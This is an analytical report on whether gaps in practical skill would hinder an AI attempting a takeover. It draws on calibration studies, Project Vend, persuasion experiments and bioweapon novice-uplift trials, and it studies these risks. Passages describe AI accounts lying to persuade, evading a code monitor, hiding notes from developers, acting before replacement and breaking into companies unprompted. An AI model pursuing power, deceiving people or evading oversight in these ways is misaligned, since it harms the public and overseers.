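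An AI might try to make up for its bad forecasts by starting carefully and stopping if things went badly. This wouldn't work well on long research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step while they searched the web for obscure facts and answered expert-level questions. Confidence at the end predicted well whether the answer was right, scoring 0.85 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, but confidence halfway through scored no more than 0.60. The models kept abandoning one line of search for another, so their halfway confidence was often about an approach they would soon drop. An AI that found out only at the last step that its takeover attempt had gone wrong probably couldn't start again, as a researcher with a wrong answer can.

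Overconfidence also appears outside text and code. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that eight models acting in a physical or simulated setting generally predicted almost complete success beforehand. Their judgments of the outcome were more accurate afterwards but still tended to be too favorable.

### Whether better self-judgement will come first

None of this shows that AI systems will stay overconfident. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models could use their confidence to make good choices, rather than asking them to state it. Leading models released since early 2024 did this increasingly well, though the ability was limited and depended on the context. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could report on how it made decisions about as well as humans can. But it also cites evidence that long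 chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it a worse judge of them. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that larger models' confidence was better calibrated on standard tasks but still badly calibrated on hard ones. The models' ratings of how much effort a task required were a better guide, so models may have useful information about their limits that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

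Developers can also train self-judgement directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating, at each step of a simulated household task, a confidence that matched whether it eventually succeeded. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, though it still had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Developers have commercial reasons to do this, because an assistant that asks for help when it needs it is more useful. They might therefore give AI systems this skill, one of Kokotajlo's three, well before the systems are any good at taking over.

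Sometimes the correction is even simpler. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts to fit the known results, which cut the average gap between its confidence and its success rate from 42 percentage points to 1. Rescaling doesn't help a model tell good work from bad, but it removes the overall overconfidence. Asking a model to look for bugs, rather than to check that the work was right, also made it less overconfident. An AI considering a plan could likewise ask itself to look for flaws in it.

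Rescaling and training both require a record of past attempts and their outcomes. An AI can get thousands of results a day from programming, but one considering a takeover has no past attempts to learn from and would have to use a correction worked out on other tasks. Barkan and colleagues suggest measuring confidence on tasks in which a model tries to slip harmful code past a monitor, which would be closer to a takeover attempt. An AI with years of experience in negotiation and management would have a better record. But it would have built that record with people who thought it was on their side, so it still wouldn't know how often it would misjudge people who had found out it wasn't.

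## How far AI systems have acquired practical skill so far

A gap in AI systems' practical knowledge protects people only while it lasts, so it matters how quickly these systems pick up practical skills. Researchers have measured this in several kinds of work that people mostly learn by doing, including shopkeeping, freelancing, persuasion and research. AI systems have improved quickly at most of them, but these skills only partly overlap with those an AI system would need to gain power.

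### Running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the model could research suppliers, deal with requests, set prices and manage stock, but its mistakes and discounts added up and the shop made no profit. Anthropic says employees goaded the shopkeeper, known as Claudius, into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For a time, Claudius also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

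Claudius had presumably read that a shop should sell goods for more than it paid for them, but it lacked a shopkeeper's resistance to customers who try to trick it for fun. Most people develop that resistance after being fooled once or twice. An AI seeking power would need the same resistance, because anyone who gathers money or influence attracts people who want some of it.

The shop did better in a second phase. AllMind's summary, also called *Project Vend*, reports that newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, replaced the original. Claudius also got customer records, a view of its stock, web search and two AI colleagues: a chief executive named Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker named Clothius. The business expanded to three locations.

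The improvement could have come from better models, tools or procedures, but IntuitionLabs points out that these arrived together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. If it came mainly from the newer models, later models should have the skill wherever they work. If it came mainly from the tools and revised instructions, then people supplied the missing know-how, and an AI acting without permission would have to replace it. Some of it wouldn't be hard to replace. For example, an AI can keep its own customer record, which would show who talked the shopkeeper into a discount last week.

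Some models build up substantial net worth running a vending business for a simulated year in Vending-Bench, a test that IntuitionLabs describes. This is some evidence of practical skill, but weaker evidence than a profitable year with real customers would be.

### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported rates of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

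That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, much faster than the "slow grind" David Hugh-Jones expected, at least for work that people can judge from the finished product.

The index is weaker evidence about skill in dealing with people, because it scores the finished work. It doesn't measure whether an AI system can win clients, notice when a client wants something other than what the brief asks for, or keep a client's goodwill after missing a deadline, all of which a freelancer also has to do.

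### Winning an argument

Persuasion is the political skill that researchers have measured best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted about something non-political.

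The human persuaders were experienced debaters and canvassers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

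| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another experiment, the persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 21 pence more per person than the neutral chat did, and the canvassers raised about 7 pence more.

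The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The groups that made more checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to be about as persuasive as accurate ones.

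The unrestricted AI therefore didn't need a subtler sense of its audience than the debaters had, much as chess computers beat grandmasters by searching further ahead. Even so, at equal speed it tied with some of the world's best-trained arguers, which is more than would be expected of a system that lacked practical skill. In most of their conversations, the humans reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

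Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Persuasion that fades within months is not much use for keeping allies through a long campaign.

The people in these experiments were also paid to talk to a stranger and had at most £1 at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and getting someone to give up a few pence is a weak test of that. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they recruited, and that the AI might not outperform someone the audience already knows and trusts.

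*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Getting a hearing

In all those experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade people. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment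 to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, although a more sensitive scale detected a small effect. A single open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot rarely found an opening. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to the site to create more openings. But rarity can't explain everything, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the argument was still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills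 seems much less persuasive than a proper argument.

On average, users also rated the covert version as more biased and more inclined to persuade, and were less willing to keep using it. This is weak evidence that inexpert manipulation will be noticed. The difference was about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale and showed up only in a comparison between large groups, so no individual user would have had good grounds for an accusation. Velez and colleagues think independent auditors would have a better chance of detecting the manipulation by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions had become more political.

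The results would not carry over neatly to an AI seeking power. The chatbot followed a cautious instruction, and its developers had not trained it for covert persuasion. An AI that advises a minister would have far more chances to persuade, because the minister asks about policy all day. It also wouldn't need to persuade thousands of voters if one official could approve what it wanted. We can't infer from a small average effect on voters whether repeated quiet advice would sway such a person.

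A secret experiment on Reddit suggests that AI can persuade people outside paid experiments when they want an argument. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts, using GPT-4o, on a forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98 per cent of human users. They lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. An earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors rated written arguments, had put GPT-4o at only about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, but Linch reasonably suspects that laboratory studies miss some of what a dishonest AI could do.

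Linch still places today's AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at influencing people in the broad sense, mainly because AI has shown so little of this ability in the real world. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen." People who are good at politics get a hearing through their reputation, their connections and the favours they are owed. An AI starts with none of these and won't gain them by producing words faster.

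### Judging research

Scientists usually learn to judge which ideas are worth pursuing by working with people who already can. Two tests from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well AI makes these judgments.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model chose each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent did the programming, so skill at writing code made little difference. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding agent and computing budget, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They compared how much computing time each side needed to reach the same result:

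multiplier = (expert's computing time)/(model's computing time).

A model scores 2 if it needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' score has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

The models still had some beginners' habits. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. In the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, the models never used a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did the human experts.

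*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Flipping a coin would produce a score at least as high as the model's about one time in 26, so when many models take the test, the best result could be luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

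Feedback is an obvious explanation for the difference. In TasteVal a model usually gets a score within ten minutes of finishing an attempt and can then try something else. In TASTE it makes one judgement and never learns how the research would have turned out. These are close to the best and worst conditions for learning from experience that Kahneman and Klein described.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this explanation by hiding the scoring method and results on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The explanation predicts such drops, but with only four problems they could be due to chance. The experts never attempted the version without scores, and their judgement might have suffered as much.

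*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. This partly fits the slow-feedback explanation, because a flaw in a study's design is usually easier to check than the importance of its question. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and found that the models did well on broad directions but much worse on concrete approaches. Slow feedback alone wouldn't predict that pattern, though the study's method also penalises good ideas that nobody happened to pursue.

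TASTE also differs from TasteVal in measuring agreement with a group of people, which may matter more for politics. The researchers in the group had to talk before they agreed on much. Their preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals in pairs. Agreement rose to 77 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made after discussion that were confident and showed a clear gap between the two proposals. Collins and Thorne described much the same among physicists.

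Someone seeking a committee's approval has to predict what the committee will like, whether or not the committee is right. TASTE is therefore probably the better guide to how an AI would cope with an institution's unwritten rules, though TasteVal is the better test of whether its research would succeed. On that reading, the TASTE result, which is the weaker of the two, is the one relevant to power-seeking, but 92 pairs of safety proposals are a very small sample for judging how an AI would deal with institutions.

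### Trust, timing and allies

Among the other skills a bid for power would need, judging whom to trust has been tested most realistically. In the shop, customers had something to gain by fooling the AI. The AI did badly at first, and its later improvement may owe much to human help. Timing has barely been tested. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to choose when to mention basic income, but a second AI model checked whether each mention sounded natural, and the system cut some forced ones before users saw them.

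Games come closest to testing whether AI systems can manage alliances. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so any promise can turn out to be false. Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022, finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league. But *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024), a study of about two dozen further games, concluded that Cicero won through strategy and still had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Today's models are far more fluent, so they may no longer have that weakness. The larger limitation is that a game of Diplomacy ends after a few hours, everyone knows the rules, and a betrayed player can't complain to whoever is responsible for Cicero.

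None of the experiments above tested whether an AI can keep allies for months as their interests change, rivals make them better offers, and they compare what they have been told. The voters in the eight-week study were not working with the chatbot on anything, and the debaters' audiences never had to rely on a promise. A proper test would give an AI something valuable to divide among people with conflicting aims, let some of them profit by breaking up the group, and check who was still cooperating six months later.

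Such a test would be slow and expensive, and its records would also be good material for teaching a model the skill. Hackenburg and colleagues faced a small version of the second problem. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported their work, does not let them share most of their transcripts, partly because someone could train a more persuasive AI on conversations labelled with their effect on opinion.

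## What biological weapons show about tacit knowledge as a barrier

Long before anyone asked whether missing tacit knowledge would hold back an AI, some researchers concluded that nobody can build a nuclear or biological weapon from written instructions alone. More recently, others have put novices in laboratories to test whether advice from AI makes up for what the instructions leave out. These trials are the closest thing to a direct test of tacit knowledge as a barrier, although growing cells is very different from gaining influence over a government ministry.

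### What written instructions leave out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. They explained in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Turning it into a bomb seemed so simple that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

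Wigner's great knowledge of physics misled him about a related craft, much as an AI that is excellent at programming might wrongly assume it is equally good at dealing with allies. But Los Alamos, which could hire thousands of people to work out the missing know-how, soon acquired it and tested a bomb little more than two years after opening.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* applies MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to the question of where a country new to nuclear weapons would find its workforce. The distinction also suggests that countries could lose the ability to make these weapons, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call "uninvention" in their paper's title. Some of the knowledge might disappear if designers stopped work and retired without training successors.

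In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complained that political scientists had never systematically studied how people acquire and use the knowledge behind biological weapons, and that many therefore assumed this knowledge spread easily. In her 2015 book of the same name, she concludes that these weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and that sponsors rarely get the results they expected, however much they spend.

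In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), Amesh Adalja, a physician who lectures on biological threats, credits the scholar Kathleen Vogel with identifying tacit knowledge as an obstacle. He says audiences almost always asked him why no large attack had happened if the weapons were so easy to make. He had no satisfying answer of his own, but found Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's convincing. However, the lack of attacks is weak evidence by itself because very few groups have tried.

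The Soviet programme is better evidence, because its scientists had almost every advantage. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent them to other facilities for production. The facilities received detailed written procedures and samples, but could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. Even after the visitors had taught the local team what it was missing, adapting the process to the site took three more years of testing, and the result differed from the original.

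She attributes such delays to where tacit knowledge is held. Some is held by individuals, who may not realise that something they do is important. Some is held by a team and disappears when the team breaks up, because no member ever had all of it. More is held in an organisation's habits, including whether its managers let people learn from one another.

These cases show that missing tacit knowledge can delay a weapons program, but not that it makes success impossible, since Stepnogorsk eventually produced the weapon. But the Soviet scientists had a government's support. A private group couldn't have summoned the original designers and might have given up.

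A team of AI agents might lose less knowledge than a human team when it breaks up. A developer that stores the weights and shared notes of a hundred cooperating agents can restart the team later with its knowledge intact. But retraining the model and deleting the notes could destroy that knowledge more completely than retirements do in a human team.

### How high is the barrier?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that a lack of tacit knowledge can't be relied on to stop people from building biological weapons. Their example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no real scientific training but built a bomb using information he found online. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, Breivik's notes show that he had to choose between alternatives and keep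 solving unexpected problems, not just follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey claim that his chemistry was more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses.

They also asked three AI models from 2024 for help recreating a live virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They think that what people call tacit knowledge is a collection of separate capabilities, and that a model may be able to put much of each into words.

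One successful bomber is a small sample, and people who try the same thing with the same websites and fail rarely leave detailed notes. Showing that a model gives accurate guidance also doesn't show that a beginner could follow it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article doesn't name the RAND paper, but it rejects the same idea. She accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side, but says it is a mistake to treat all of it as tips of that kind. A beginner also can't tell whether a model's advice is right. She criticises most assessments for looking only at the first stage of a weapons programme. A disease agent isn't yet a weapon, and each later stage needs different skills and gives the project another chance to fail.

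Some of this disagreement is about which skills matter. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimate how long a beginner needs to learn different kinds of laboratory skill:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
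| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common faults | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a fault that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic skills. The Soviet engineers at Stepnogorsk were stuck on a harder task, reliable large-scale production, because their government wanted it. Both sides could therefore be right: missing tacit knowledge could hold back governments that want an arsenal but not individuals who would settle for much less.

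An AI seeking power may need only the political equivalent of the first few rows to cheat one company out of its money, but if it tried to keep control of a country, it would keep running into problems that nobody had documented.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Vogel was one of the trial's advisers.

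The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with their safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could spend up to 156 hours over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks or gave them written procedures. They also had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

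Three of the five tasks stood in for the main stages of making a virus, using low-risk materials. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Success rates on the separate tasks were as follows:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
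| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. This difference fell just short of statistical significance across all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

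Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit, but a transformation is unlikely.

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the main comparison had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated how many would finish, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

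Nine people finished, but the rates in the table imply that only about four of the 153 would have managed both DNA assembly and virus production if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. Part of the difference comes from people who dropped out and so failed at everything, but some participants were probably much better than the rest. Because the danger needs only one capable person, the average success rate is a poor measure of it.

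### Hands or bad advice

Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit skills that students usually learn from a mentor, such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the people with neither a mentor nor AI succeeded. This doesn't fit very well with the idea that AI can explain laboratory work but can't give people the practical skills to do it.

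The participants may have learned by watching videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Much of what a mentor shows a student is tacit only because no one has written it down, and a video can record it without anyone putting it into words.

Assembling DNA went much worse, and part of that task is done on a computer. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection before joining them in the laboratory. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the AI group's chat records and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice at this stage.

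In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group counted as having requested the correct pieces, but many of them also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their final attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent that the original count implied.

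The 29 were probably also better than average at the laboratory work, so 41 per cent may be too high for everyone else. Even so, bad advice seems to explain many of the failures. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that beginners can't recognise an AI's mistakes, but it also means this part of the barrier shrinks whenever the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer poorly worded questions better.

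There doesn't yet seem to be a published laboratory trial with those newer models. In an essay on the website of METR, which evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors explains why such trials lag behind new models. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while the participants were at work. The author proposes running such trials every six months.

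Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would double if a repeat trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently expect other obstacles to remain even if AI removes much of the tacit knowledge barrier.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos, with results somewhat more favourable to AI. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. Three of the five with an AI model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone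 who got stuck, so the results don't show how participants would have done without that help.

While preparing the trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that one version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The model presumably had general information about laboratory equipment but not about the machines on that bench. A text-only model with research tools did not seem to have this problem.

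### When the whole task is on a computer

AI helps beginners much more with computer-based biology tasks than with physical lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts who had the internet but no AI had scores on four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three.

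Accuracy can improve fourfold and still be low. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts average accuracy at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. If those figures are right, people with AI still got most answers wrong. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question on the tests that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison.

The models often did better alone than with a beginner in charge. The beginners, who were supposed to add judgement, often failed to get the models' best answers or didn't use those answers. Models have improved since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5's biological knowledge and found that it outscored every human expert who had taken the same tests.

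A review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, concludes that AI currently helps mainly with digital rather than physical work. That seems right, but the laboratory trial also required people to finish a long chain of steps, where one mistake could ruin the whole attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly asked for separate answers. A person who gets each of ten steps right 80 per cent of the time will finish all ten only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Any long project has this problem, whether the work is physical or digital.

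### Testing the wrong people

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Someone with biological training can ask better questions and notice when an answer makes no sense, so they should get more out of the same model. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training to benefit more than complete beginners. If they are right, trials with novices will detect a danger only some time after it has appeared among people with more training.

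One argument for testing novices anyway is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million would contain about 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists would probably include none. But past attackers have often been trained. The FBI concluded that an army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

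The METR essay says researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, but warns that these will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. No one appears to have completed such a trial in a laboratory.

The objection applies even more strongly to an AI that needs human help, because it could choose its helpers. It could search thousands of candidates for someone who already has the skill it lacks, and an average undergraduate with eight weeks available is a poor proxy for that person.

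### A group whose failures went unrecognised

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader predicted the end of the world, tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological weapons. None of the attempts is known to have killed anyone, though the group had thousands of members, plenty of money, and followers with graduate training in science. If clumsy attempts give useful warnings, this group should have provided several.

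In the summer of 1993, members of Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax bacteria from the group's building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, and officials collected a sample of liquid from outside the building. Takahashi and colleagues (2004) report in *Bacillus anthracis Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* that scientists tested the sample between 1999 and 2001 and found anthrax bacteria. A search for people who might have fallen ill in 1993 found none.

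The attempt failed and people noticed something, but they did not recognise it as an attack, so the chain from failure to correction broke at its fourth link. The officials had the evidence in storage for years. AI developers similarly keep enormous logs, which are of no use until somebody thinks of a reason to examine them.

By then Aum Shinrikyo was also working on chemical weapons. In June 1994 its members killed seven people by releasing a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto. Police at first suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the injured. Nine months later the group used the same agent on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The authorities broke up the group only after the Tokyo attack.

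*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011), which draws on interviews with former members, compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette. Most attempts fail, just as most chambers are empty, and each failure makes the group look less dangerous than it is. Anyone who had known about the failures in 1993 might well have concluded that the group was incompetent, which was true of its work with biological weapons, but it could still find another way to kill people.

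This is evidence against the hope that early failures will put people on their guard. But it is a single case, and detection was harder because few people in 1993 were looking for biological attacks and the police were wary of investigating a religious organisation. People who already expect AI systems to misbehave may respond better to warning signs, such as an unexplained file transfer, than Tokyo's officials did to a strange smell.

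The case also counts against the idea that an inexpert group will wait until it has more skill. Aum Shinrikyo had good reason to practise for longer, but its leader's prophecies made delay unattractive. By March 1995 its leaders knew the police were about to raid them, and they hoped the attack on the underground would disrupt the raid. An AI whose developers are about to replace it would be in much the same position.

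### From the laboratory to politics

The trials suggest that beginners can learn much of the manual skill in laboratory work within weeks. Each participant worked alone, so the trials don't test social skill, which makes up most of political skill.

In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of state biological weapons programmes, the hardest part was often getting specialists with different knowledge to work together for years, under managers who let them learn. That takes a skill close to holding a coalition together, and a lack of it held back even governments that could order people to cooperate.

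Laboratory work is also more forgiving than politics in some ways. Participants in the trial could attempt each task as often as they liked, and they got results within a day when they sent their assembled DNA for checking. Political opponents become less cooperative when they discover a plan, and they rarely explain what gave it away. A low barrier in biology would therefore not imply a low barrier in politics.

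However, the trials measured how well people do with advice from AI, whereas an AI seeking power might act for itself. Some of what held the novices back would then disappear. For instance, 40 per cent of the AI group in the eight-week trial never showed a model a photograph of their work. An AI sending its own messages wouldn't need anyone to ask it the right question. The computer-based tests, in which models often did better without the beginner, are probably a closer guide to what such an AI could do with email and documents.

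An AI still needs people or machines to do physical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments and run the equipment. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of the breakdowns. Someone requesting an experiment no longer needs those skills only because other people have supplied them. Chan and colleagues describe another robotic system that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. Manual skill is therefore becoming less of a barrier for machines too, at least in laboratories that people have set up for them.

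Secrecy hampers learning in weapons programmes and would hamper an AI's learning too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that make learning harder. A team that can't publish or ask outsiders for help has to rediscover what others already know. Similarly, if copies of an AI were practising something their developers had forbidden and avoided sharing notes so that nobody could find them, each copy would have to repeat the others' mistakes.

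Fear of discovery can set a weapons programme back even if nobody discovers it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that approaching inspections or police activity have led programmes to pause work, move equipment and possibly destroy documents, in cases including Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo. An AI that expected an audit might likewise delete the notes from which its copies were learning. But Aum Shinrikyo responded to an approaching police raid by attacking, so fear of discovery can also make a desperate group act sooner.

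## What the AI break-ins of 2026 show about inexpert attempts

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real companies without anyone telling them to. Unlike the members of Aum Shinrikyo, who knew they were attacking someone, the agents sometimes badly misunderstood their own situation. The largest episode began in July as a test of hacking skill at OpenAI and spread to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents hacked very well but were wrong about a simple fact that the people running the test could have told them.

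### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use only that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control. The designers didn't intend to include impossible tasks, but it is often hard to tell beforehand what a flaw will let an attacker do.

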